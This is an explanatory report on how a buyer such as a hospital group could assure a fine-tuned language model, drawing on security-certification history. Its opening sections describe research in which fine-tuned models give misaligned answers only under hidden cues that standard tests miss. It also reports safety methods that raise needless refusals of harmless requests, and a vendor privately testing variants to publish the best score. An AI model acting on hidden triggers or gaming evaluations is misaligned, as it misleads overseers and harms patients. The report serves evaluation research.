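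A hospital's vendor would not knowingly train on malicious examples, but milder flaws in the data may be enough to cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted, but both caused some. When the researchers tuned models on bad advice, such as risky financial tips, misalignment usually grew as the models fitted the training data more closely. Developers commonly use that fit to judge whether training is working, so training can appear to be going well while the model becomes more misaligned.

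Even fine-tuning on answers that are appropriate in one setting can make a model give misaligned answers in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tuned four open models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, as it often is in scientific research. They then asked about data that called for privacy, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The models gave misaligned answers to between 12% and 31% of these questions, up from at most 2.4% before tuning. Training on animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, raised the share of misaligned answers about gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

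The change barely showed up on general tests. None of the tuned models exceeded 2% on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. The experimenters had built their datasets to produce the effect, and their test questions resembled the training questions in form. But rewording the test questions weakened the effect without removing it, and the effect also appeared after training on Dolly, a dataset not designed to produce it.

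The hospital's vendor could have the same problem if its data included messages between clinicians. A doctor may rightly send a patient's results to a colleague, but a model that learned to do so might also send them to a relative who asks. This could happen even if the vendor truthfully claims that a clinician approved every training reply.

### When misalignment depends on a cue

General tests can also miss conditional misalignment. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues triggered it with cues that resembled the harmful part of the training data. In one experiment, they tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

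In another experiment, changing the standing instructions had a much larger effect. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Under standard conditions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The experimenters then added an innocuous instruction to format each answer as Python text. Misaligned answers rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1 when the mixture was 20% insecure code, and to 25% and 43% when it was 90%.

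Attempts to remove the misalignment afterwards worked better, but not completely. The experimenters tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the formatting instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The experimenters also tried inoculation prompting, in which an instruction added during training makes the bad behaviour look requested, so the model is less likely to learn it as its default behaviour. This removed misalignment under standard conditions, but in one test even an instruction to be truth-seeking brought some of it back.

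These results limit what a clean test report can establish. The recipe model answered each of the eight standard questions 100 times without a misaligned answer. By the 3/*n* rule, those 800 clean answers put its failure rate on the standard questions below about 0.4%. The bound is valid but does not cover questions about fishing. Asking the standard questions another 10,000 times would tighten the bound without revealing the problem. EMERGE found that a rate of zero can hide particular behaviours, and here the rate also depends on the wording of the question.

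Suppose the hospital vendor's training data included replies from a clinic whose staff often told patients to stop taking a medicine without asking why they wanted to stop. Every message from that clinic began with the same header, and the data also included thousands of sound replies from elsewhere. An evaluator who typed plain questions might see only good advice, while patients whose messages had a similar header might get the clinic's bad advice. To have a chance of finding the bad advice, the evaluator would need to test with the live service's instructions and message templates, and know enough about the training data to choose cues likely to trigger it.

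Dubiński and colleagues showed that diluting bad examples with good ones, which any vendor might do without knowing it, can hide misalignment from the usual tests. They used data that they knew to be bad, so their experiments do not measure how often a vendor's ordinary data produces hidden misalignment.

### Preserving and restoring safety

Vendors can limit the damage fine-tuning does to safety. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 30 published methods for doing this into four groups, which differ in when they are applied and what they require.

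| Approach | When it acts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | During the vendor's training | The training data and control of the training |
| Weight repair | After training | The tuned weights and a safety-trained reference model |
| Unlearning | After training | The tuned weights, with examples of what to forget and what to keep |
| Steering | Whenever the model answers | Access to the model's internal activity as it runs |

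A buyer with hosted access has none of these things, so the hospital group would have to rely on its vendor to apply one.

Constrained fine-tuning has produced some of the largest improvements. Alssum and colleagues tested several versions, and the one they judged best, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a small store of harmful requests. For each stored request *x*, it records *z*, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next piece of text. Training then minimises

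L = L_task + λ · average of ‖f(*x*) − *z*‖²

where L_task is the ordinary error on the vendor's examples, f(*x*) is the current model's scores for the stored request, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The model can learn the new task, but it pays a penalty for drifting away from its earlier response to harmful requests.

Training on 250 stored examples alongside 5,000 mathematics problems cut compliance with harmful requests from 66% to 0.5%. Accuracy on the mathematics fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. When the experimenters made 10% of the training data harmful, the method kept compliance at 2.3%, compared with 76.7% after ordinary tuning. But the model tuned this way refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded alarming, up from 1.3%. Some requests of this kind need an answer, such as when a patient asks how many painkillers would be dangerous because a child has just swallowed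 some.

Another method in the same study, which keeps the model's internal activity close to the original's, let through 2.7% of harmful requests when 10% of the training data was harmful and 55.6% when 20% was. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to have used a safety-preserving method unless the vendor also says which method it used and what was in the data. The experiments used fairly old and small models, the largest with about 7 billion weights.

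Mixing in more safety examples is simpler but doesn't always help. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many can make a model reject harmless questions. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that, for models trained to reason at length, some safety datasets help little or do harm, and those that work often reduce reasoning ability. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples to their 1,000 examples about research data, and the privacy problem persisted. Examples from the affected subject fixed the problem, but a vendor can supply those only if it knows which subject is affected.

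Weight repair is attractive because it needs no further training. Han and Takahashi take a safety-trained original and compare its average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, that is associated with refusing. For a table of weights W in a fine-tuned model, the repair is

W′ = W + λ*v*(*v*ᵀW)

Multiplying both sides by *v*ᵀ gives *v*ᵀW′ = (1 + λ)*v*ᵀW, because *v*ᵀ*v* = 1. The repair therefore strengthens the part of the output that lies along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. With λ at 0.2, the value used for the main results on small models, the part along *v* grows by a fifth.

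On the Llama models, the repair raised the average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. Averaged over all four kinds of test, the repair recovered about 55% of the loss on the Llama models but only 36% on the Qwen models, where gains in safety came with a sharper rise in needless refusals and a sharper drop in general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair withstands attackers who adapt to it.

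*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) refines the idea by limiting the change to the parts of the weights most active on harmful requests, so that ordinary replies stay much the same. In a preliminary test on a medical Llama-2 model, a simpler version of the method cut the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%.

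Both repairs are designed to affect refusal, which is only part of what the hospital group wants. Refusing more often will not help a model recognise a heart attack, and it might stop the model from discussing one. Seth and colleagues also warn against treating a higher refusal rate by itself as certification.

Adding instructions to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it may help little and can cause new failures. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that had broken medical ethics more than 80% of the time. The models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One of them, the small MedGemma model, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%. Any repair produces a new configuration, which the vendor has to test again for both the original failures and new ones.

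### What a buyer can infer from the base model's record

A buyer can still use the base model's record to rule out bases that were unsafe to begin with, to set a baseline for judging the product, and to see which failures the developer already knew about. But the record does not provide a failure rate for the fine-tuned model, and the evidence from matched pairs does not support a confident guess about whether fine-tuning raised or lowered that rate.

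The most useful addition would be a comparison of the base and fine-tuned models on the same test messages, with the same judge and settings. The test has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. If the base model fails on 1% of messages and the fine-tuned model on 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The vendor should also say how many times it ran the training, how much the safety scores varied between runs, and how it chose the version it sells.

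A buyer can also put somewhat more trust in the base model's record if the fine-tuning examples resemble what that model would have written itself, as in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues. Knowing where the examples came from, what templates they share and which ones the vendor removed would help an evaluator choose cues to test. Vendors seldom volunteer this information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% had disclosed training datasets.

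Finally, the buyer needs to know what the vendor did after its last safety test. Vendors often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Shen and colleagues tested a compressed Qwen model that recovered 93% of the facts in tidy cases, but its score for extracting information fell by 60% when they surrounded the facts with irrelevant detail. If the vendor tested its model before compressing it, the hospital would have to rely less on the vendor's results as well as the base developer's.

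## How product security certification works and what it costs

A buyer that cannot rely on the base developer's results or the vendor's own could ask an independent laboratory to test the finished model. Governments have run similar schemes for computer security products since the 1980s, because a bank or a ministry cannot tell by looking at a firewall whether it will keep attackers out. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria describe certification as a remedy for markets of the kind Akerlof analysed, but warn that it can easily reassure customers without reducing their risk.

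### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In the late 1960s, US defence agencies began sharing computers among many users at once and needed to stop people without clearance from reading classified files. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Its classes ran from C1, which required basic access controls, up to A1, which required formal verification, a mathematical check of the design. Engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) did the evaluations at public expense. An evaluation often took two or three years, so approved products lagged well behind those on general sale.

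Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* records 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only four of them at class A1. Vendors had trouble predicting the results. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators placed it in C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the Orange Book did not require for the lower classes, and vendors hired staff to write them. A certificate for "safe" models would cause the same disputes if its criteria were as open to interpretation.

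European governments developed their own scheme, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Under ITSEC, the vendor arranged and paid for the evaluation, and commercial laboratories did most of it. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations.

In 1994 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a narrower scheme, FIPS 140, for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Independent laboratories rate a device's resistance to tampering from level 1 to level 4, but they don't examine the applications that run on it. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* describes a wide gap between the top two levels. A vendor can reach level 3 by setting the circuit in epoxy resin, but an attacker can scrape the resin off some devices with a knife. Level 4 is so demanding that few devices have reached it, and many vendors aim for an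 unofficial "level 3.5".

In the 1990s, the US and its allies agreed to replace their national schemes with one standard, which became the Common Criteria. It kept the European arrangement, in which vendors pay for evaluations and commercial laboratories do all but the most demanding ones. It also let people write different requirements for different classes of product, whereas the Orange Book had applied one military policy to everything. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that there were 31 member countries in 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

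### One product's route to a certificate

Suppose a start-up makes a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box in which banks keep cryptographic keys. To get a Common Criteria certificate in the United States, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. The start-up looks for a protection profile, a document that sets security requirements for a whole class of products. A profile lists threats, such as an attacker intercepting messages, and assumptions, such as the box standing in a locked room. It then sets objectives that answer the threats and turns them into detailed requirements.
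2. The start-up writes a security target, which states what its own module does, where customers will use it and how thoroughly the laboratory should examine it. The security target may claim to meet a protection profile, but it does not have to.
3. The security target also marks out the target of evaluation, the exact part of the product that the laboratory will examine. This can be less than the customer buys.
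4. The start-up prepares the documents that the laboratory needs, including descriptions of how it designed and built the module.
5. An accredited commercial laboratory studies the documents and tests the module against the security target. If it finds a flaw, the start-up must fix it or remove the affected feature from the evaluation.
6. The national body reviews the laboratory's work, publishes a summary, issues the certificate and adds the module to a public list. The laboratory's full report stays private.

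A bank choosing from the list should still read the security target to check whether its threats and assumptions match the bank's own. If the hospital group's vendor went through this process, the protection profile would set requirements for any model that answers patients. The vendor would put its claims about chest pain, records and cues in the security target, and the configuration it submitted would be the target of evaluation.

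Brochures often feature the evaluation assurance level, a grade from EAL1 to EAL7. EAL1 requires little more than functional testing, while EAL7 requires thorough testing and a formally verified design. Sun and colleagues explain that the grade reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. A module whose security target claims only that it records every login could earn EAL6, but an EAL4 module that claims to withstand drilling and electrical probing may well be safer. A higher grade is a reason to prefer one product over another only when both make the same claims and those claims cover what the buyer needs.

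For the hospital group, a top grade for the claim that a model never reveals its instructions would provide no evidence about chest pain.

Even careful evaluation did not reliably produce products that could withstand attack. In the late 1990s, an industry emerged of researchers looking for weaknesses in commercial software. Lipner writes that their work showed that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

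### Costs and delays

Published figures for the cost of an evaluation differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) reports studies that put a typical evaluation at $250,000 and two years. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) uses $100,000 as a round figure for one laboratory evaluation, but estimates that a start-up selling hardware security modules would spend several million euros and several years on the whole process. Prices also vary by country, and an evaluation in Germany, which has a reputation for strictness, costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary.

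The most recent figure comes from Jonathan Rolf, who until recently directed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme. In an interview with Daly (2026), he said that keeping products certified can cost a vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and perhaps more than a million. This is one person's informed estimate, and it covers a continuing programme rather than one evaluation.

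The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the US scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). Laboratories told it that vendors took about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the review, quotes a Cisco director as saying that the process commonly took 10 to 18 months and that six would be ideal. The head of one laboratory said that testing itself could take as little as two to four weeks and could run while the vendor was still developing the product. Much of the delay therefore probably came from paperwork, late starts and waiting.

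Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products. But GAO found that nobody had measured whether the scheme was effective. NIAP had not collected the laboratories' records of flaws and fixes, because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and one of the scheme's main critics, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation had some benefit but was not cost-effective.

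### Obsolete versions and missing patches

A slow evaluation does more harm when a product changes quickly. If a vendor releases a new version every six months and an evaluation takes 18 months, the certified version is three releases old when the certificate arrives. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the current versions, and seven said the list left out products they needed.

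Security patches make the problem worse, because a certificate covers a particular version and a patch creates one that the laboratory has not examined. A customer whose rules require the certified version must either keep running software with a known weakness or break the rules. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* counts this among the main failings of the Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Both treat a product as finished when it reaches the laboratory, although vendors of ordinary software issue patches every month.

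The US scheme offered a partial way around this. A vendor that joined a maintenance programme could ask to have only the changes in a new version evaluated. Vendors could also submit a product before its release to get the certificate sooner after launch, and one vendor that GAO visited had done so.

Hosted software has no obvious version to certify. Rolf told Daly that the Common Criteria depend on testing a product at one point in time, while cloud services change constantly, and that AI raises similar difficulties. The hospital group's vendor could change its instructions, filter and adapter on different days of the same week, and each change would produce a configuration that no laboratory had tested.

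### How fixed costs protect established sellers

A laboratory's fee depends little on how many copies of a product the vendor sells, so a $250,000 evaluation adds $25,000 to the cost of each copy if the vendor sells ten and 25 cents if it sells a million. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Route Fifty that large vendors could afford millions of dollars for evaluations, while companies with annual revenues of $10 million to $50 million had trouble paying.

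If the cost of certification depends mainly on paperwork and fees, whether a product is certified will reflect the vendor's size rather than the product's soundness. A small company with an excellent patient-message model might not apply, while a large company with a mediocre one pays the fees and gets certified.

Established sellers can also push for requirements that raise their rivals' costs. According to Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability*, smartcard makers pressed laboratories to require makers of competing security products to use computers cut off from outside networks for development. This would not stop a capable attacker, but it would greatly inconvenience companies that rely on online development tools.

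### Why smartcards did better

Certification has worked best in a few specialised markets, most notably smartcards, the chip cards used for payments and identification. Many smartcards earned EAL4 with some requirements added from higher levels.

Anderson's chapter gives two causes. Industry rules and laws on electronic signatures required certified devices, so vendors had a reason to pay for certification. In Europe, SOG-IS, a committee of officials from national intelligence agencies, kept the evaluations honest for a time. Its members had the expertise to recognise a poor evaluation.

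The nature of the product probably helped too. A smartcard does a few well-defined things, its maker can sell the same design in very large numbers, and the chip changes less often than a computer's operating system. The vendor can therefore spread the cost of one evaluation over many sales, and the certificate stays relevant for longer. The hospital's model, by contrast, answers open-ended questions for a few customers and may change every month.

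Even smartcard evaluations sometimes focused on the wrong threat. Their protection profiles emphasized keeping the chip's design secret, but most real attackers probed the chip or measured its power use, which didn't require knowing the design.

### Attempts at repair

By 2005 some national bodies had begun to question whether detailed evaluations worked. According to Lipner, they eventually concluded that examining large amounts of design documentation brought no benefit. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would run narrow tests of specified features instead.

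Collaborative protection profiles followed in 2015. Companies in an industry write one profile for each class of product, with advice from governments and academics, and every vendor's product in that class must meet the same requirements. The idea was to move away from assurance levels and stop vendors from using evaluations against one another. Specifying the tests in advance also makes results easier to repeat and compare.

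Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* concludes that vendors' interests have captured the certification system outside Europe. Japanese companies, for example, offer certified fax machines that work like ordinary fax machines and do not encrypt faxes. If the companies that sell patient-message models wrote their own profile, they might require polite replies and accurate opening hours but leave out the handling of messages about chest pain because it is hard to get right.

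The European Union addresses updates more directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Its rules on keeping certificates current allow a certificate to include a patch management process. After evaluators assess how the vendor handles patches, the vendor can apply them under that process.

An amendment by the European Commission (2025) limits what vendors can change in this way. A change that may reduce the assurance expressed in the certificate is major and should lead to re-evaluation. The Commission also provides for reassessing an unchanged product when new threats to it emerge. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date, and if it fails, the body withdraws the certificate.

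If a similar scheme covered fine-tuned models, a vendor might be able to fix a display fault under an approved process. Retraining the model would be harder to treat as a patch, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken safety training. Almost any new set of weights may therefore adversely affect the assurance and would count as a major change.

### The cost for a fine-tuned model

Frequent updates can make an AI model expensive to certify or leave its certificate out of date. If an evaluation costs *E*, the vendor has *k* versions evaluated each year, and *B* buyers split the bill equally, each buyer pays *Ek*/*B* a year. As an invented example, suppose the hospital's vendor has 10 buyers, releases 12 updates a year, and pays $300,000 per evaluation. Evaluating every update costs $3.6 million a year, or $360,000 per buyer. Evaluating only the first costs $30,000 per buyer, but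 the certificate then describes the model in use for about one month of the year.

With 1,000 buyers, evaluating every update would cost each of them only $3,600. The problem is therefore most severe for specialised models with few customers, the kind that fine-tuning makes cheap to produce. More buyers would not remove the delay, however. If each evaluation took six months, every improvement, including corrections to dangerous advice, would reach patients six months late.

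The table compares some cheaper designs. It assumes that an automated retest costs $10,000 and an evaluation of one change costs $60,000.

| Design | Yearly cost per buyer | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of all 12 updates | $360,000 | Prompt updates |
| Full evaluation of four larger updates | $120,000 | Quick fixes between releases |
| One full evaluation, then 11 evaluations of changes only | $96,000 | Evidence about side effects elsewhere in the model |
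| One full evaluation, then 11 automated retests | $41,000 | Evidence about failures outside the stored tests |
| One full evaluation only | $30,000 | Evidence about the other 11 updates |

Automated retests probably offer the best value. A laboratory could keep 3,000 messages about chest pain and send them to every new version, and the buyer would learn quickly if an update had made the model worse on that subject. But stored tests cannot reveal a failure that nobody anticipated, such as one that appears only when a message has a certain header, and they do not replace the specialists who spend days looking for new ways to trick the model. If the vendor learns the messages, it can train the model to answer them, so the laboratory has to keep them secret and regularly replace some of them, which adds to the cost.

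Evaluating only the changes works much better for conventional software than for model weights. GAO noted that when a few parts of a product perform all its security functions, the laboratory may be able to examine only those parts. A fine-tuned model has no such separation, so even after an update that added only 500 examples about billing, the laboratory would have to test the model's answers about medicines too. Evaluating only the change makes more sense when the vendor alters something outside the model, such as the screen where nurses review its replies.

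A laboratory could also assess the vendor's update process, as EUCC does for patches. The process might require the vendor to run agreed tests before each release and restore the previous version if a test fails. This costs little per update and lets the vendor act quickly, but the buyer loses independent evidence about each version and has to trust the vendor to follow the process even when a deadline is near. Unannounced checks by the laboratory would reduce the risk that the vendor skips steps.

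Another way to save money is to reserve full evaluation for dangerous uses. European product safety law already does this. Cars need explicit approval, usually after independent testing, while toy makers can declare that their own products comply. Similarly, a model that only confirms appointments might need only the vendor's declaration, while a model that responds to symptoms would need laboratory evaluation. But buyers who rely on a declaration would have no independent check, and vendors would have a reason to describe their products as low-risk. A patient replying to an appointment reminder may also mention chest pain, so the hospital group would need to classify a model by the messages it can receive rather than by the job the vendor advertises.

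### Baker's verdict on security testing

The cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker considers this history as a guide for AI in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for a series published by Microsoft. Baker writes that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing anyone has to an answer to computer security, but calls it "at best a partial success". Baker thinks the reasons for its failures are partly politics and policy, and that they may indicate how AI safety standards will succeed and fail.

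A laboratory testing a firewall has a clearer idea of what counts as failure than one testing a model's medical advice. This limits the comparison with AI, but it also makes Baker's verdict more discouraging for AI, since security testing struggled even with the easier task. The political causes also apply to AI, because model vendors have as much reason as smartcard makers to seek requirements that suit them, and public bodies can find it just as hard to retain skilled evaluators.

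In its introduction to the series, Microsoft adds that the experts from eight fields agreed that a testing scheme's early design choices are hard to scale down or undo later. For example, more than two decades after the Orange Book, the US scheme's confidentiality agreements still kept the programme's managers from collecting the evidence that would have shown whether evaluation worked. A scheme for fine-tuned models could avoid this by requiring laboratories, from the first contract, to publish anonymous totals of the failures they find, and buyers to report failures that appear after certification.

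## What was tested and what is actually used

An accurate certificate from a careful laboratory can still mislead the buyer. It applies only to the evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version, settings and surroundings that the laboratory tested. If the vendor submits only part of the product, or the buyer sets it up differently, the certificate doesn't describe the product in use. Both happened with a well-known operating system in the 1990s.

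### Windows NT 3.5

In the summer of 1995, the NSA gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating under the Orange Book. A C2 system had to let a file's owner control who could open it, and had to keep a record of users' actions that those users could not erase. The NSA tested NT on two Compaq computers without working floppy disk drives. According to *NT scales C2 security heights* (Webster, 1999), the rating also required customers to turn networking off and make file permissions very restrictive.

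The floppy drives mattered because a PC could start from a floppy disk instead of its hard drive. Windows would not be running, so it could not protect the files. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) describes a consultant who did this at a conference that spring and read, copied and deleted protected files without leaving a trace.

The Defense Information Systems Agency was about to install NT across a network of 6,500 machines. A company it had hired to review NT concluded in June that the floppy problem meant NT could not provide the protections C2 required. The agency's chief information officer, who did not know this, approved the installations because the NSA had just certified NT. The NSA told reporters that no system could earn C2 if an unauthorised person could start it from a floppy disk. Its own test had excluded this possibility, but most people used their PCs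 in a way that allowed it.

The head of Microsoft's certification team said administrators should restrict access to the power switch, the floppy drive and the computer's case. Security experts replied that users rarely followed such rules. Several of the article's sources worked with companies selling devices that lock floppy drives, so they stood to gain from the criticism. But Microsoft's team leader agreed that a knowledgeable user could get around NT's protections.

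Microsoft had also limited what the NSA examined. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* acknowledged that the NSA had finished evaluating NT only as a standalone machine and was still working on its networking. But it also promoted NT as a complete secure solution for desktops, servers and networks, and claimed that rivals such as Novell could not match it. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says the company left components out to save time, not because they would have failed. That may be true, but customers could not check it from the rating. NT 4.0 did not earn a C2 rating that covered networked use until December 1999, more than four years after the first rating.

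### Why vendors leave components out

A former evaluator who signs as Jeff explains the vendor's reasoning in Microsoft's *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*. Jeff imagines selling an operating system to governments that require a certificate. Each component in the evaluation adds to the cost of preparing evidence, and the evaluators may demand expensive design changes. The cheapest way to get a certificate to advertise is to submit the core of the system with a few drivers and utilities, and leave out graphics and complicated networking. Jeff reports that every vendor the evaluators worked with eventually asked for the minimum changes needed to pass.

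Competition does not correct this if every vendor leaves the same networking feature out of its evaluated configuration, because customers have no certified alternative and no vendor loses a sale over the omission. Jeff suggests that buyers ask vendors to compete on how useful their evaluated configurations are. For example, a customer setting up a website would have good reason to choose a system whose evaluation included the web server and database over one whose evaluation covered only basic networking.

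The hospital group could do this by describing its intended setup when it invites bids, including the connection to appointment records and the templates for patients' messages. Otherwise, a vendor might submit its model without connecting it to the records and allow only one message per conversation. The model could then pass every test of whether it discloses another patient's records, because it would have no access to them.

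The British scheme's *Certified Product List* warned purchasers that evaluators might not have examined all of a product's security features, and that using the product with different hardware or more networking could expose new weaknesses. Buyers who looked only for a product's name on the list could easily miss these warnings.

### The IBM 4758

Narrowing an evaluation does the most harm when it leaves out the part that enforces what the buyer cares about. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes such a case. IBM's 4758, a hardware security module, had a FIPS 140 level 4 rating, the highest available. Tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected it from break-ins.

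The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but left out the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM program that controlled which operations the device would perform. This program was supposed to stop any one person from recovering the most sensitive keys. For compatibility with older equipment, it also accepted an outdated type of key short enough to guess by trying every possibility. In 2001 Bond published an attack that did not require breaking through any of the physical defences. It combined operations the program allowed, so that the device released its strong keys under protection an attacker could undo.

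The level 4 rating accurately described the hardware, but a bank also needed to know whether one dishonest employee could extract its keys. A laboratory could leave a similar question unanswered if it tested the weights of the hospital's model without the software that chooses which patient's record to open. Even a model that always refuses to discuss other patients might reveal private information if that software gave it the wrong record and labelled it as the right one.

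### The Ware Report's three certifications

In 1970, a task force chaired by Willis Ware had already recommended checking more than the product. Its report to the US Department of Defense, usually called the Ware Report, concerned classified information on shared computers. It divided certification into three parts:

- **Design certification** tests whether the safeguards built into a system work and are adequate together.
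- **Installation certification** checks that those safeguards are present and working where the system is in use, and that the organisation's procedures and physical security support them.
- **Recertification** repeats some of the checks periodically, after malfunctions, and after maintenance or modification.

The Ware Report allowed operators simply to report minor changes, but it called for new tests if a change might have affected the safeguards.

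Murdoch and colleagues classify the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria as design certification only. Government retained the other two parts, installation certification and recertification, but whoever ran the system became responsible for them. Microsoft told NT customers that no operating system is ever "C2 certified", because certification applies to a particular installation. A guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, covered recertification and its relationship to change control.

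To reproduce the evaluated configuration of Windows NT 4.0, customers had to follow a Microsoft checklist that included removing a networking service and preventing the computer from being started from another disk. Completing the checklist only made the installation eligible for certification, according to Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration*. An accredited body still had to consider physical security and administrative procedures.

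Companies outside government may have no one assigned to this work. Murdoch and colleagues found that the payment industry often treated installation checks as an afterthought and did them less rigorously than design checks. Visa and MasterCard ran schemes that included some installation tests but did not publish the results.

For the hospital group, an installation check would cover the live service, including the message templates, the records connection, and what nurses do when the model passes them an urgent message. It would also need to confirm that the vendor had delivered the right product, because a name may not be enough to identify it. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* shows two infusion pumps, both labelled "BodyGuard 545". To increase the dose, a nurse presses 2 on one and 5 on the other. According to Anderson, selling different devices as the same product is a common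 way to reduce compliance costs.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

A similar confusion over names affected an AI model in April 2025. LMArena runs a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and it turns the votes into scores. The programmer Simon Willison's *llama 4* records that when Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version in second place.

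The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena promised to add the downloadable version and change its policies. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's report that the released version ranked 32nd.

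Some of the experimental version's appeal came from how it presented its answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, that version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, but a company that downloaded Maverick because it ranked second would have received a model that ranked far lower.

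LMArena's rules made such a mismatch possible. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the public one. They also counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena did not require companies to publish the scores of private variants, so a company could test many and publish only the best score.

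To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company could have published only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and the result for identical copies does not depend on whose model is better.

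Safety tests have the same weakness if vendors can discard bad results. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of chest-pain messages. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 of them with no failures. If a vendor submits 27 equally unsafe versions, and the evaluator tests each one on new messages, the chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private variants a company can test at once. An evaluator of fine-tuned models could likewise report failed attempts alongside the successful one.

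### What makes up a fine-tuned model's configuration

To know whether the hospital group is using the tested model, an evaluator has to record everything that can change a reply.

| Part of the configuration | What it controls | A change the hospital group might not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the base model has learned | The vendor switches to a newer base |
| Adapter | What fine-tuning added | The host loads a cheaper adapter |
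| Numerical precision | How exactly the computer stores each weight | The vendor rounds the weights to save memory |
| System prompt | The vendor's standing instructions | The vendor limits replies to 60 words |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affects the choice of words | The vendor allows more variety in replies |
| Filters | Which messages and replies get through | A new filter blocks messages about overdoses |
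| Tools | What the model can look up or do | The model gains access to prescriptions |
| Retrieved documents | Reference texts supplied with a message | An outdated medicine leaflet enters the collection |
| Memory | What the model carries over from earlier conversations | The model recalls a patient blaming chest pain on indigestion |

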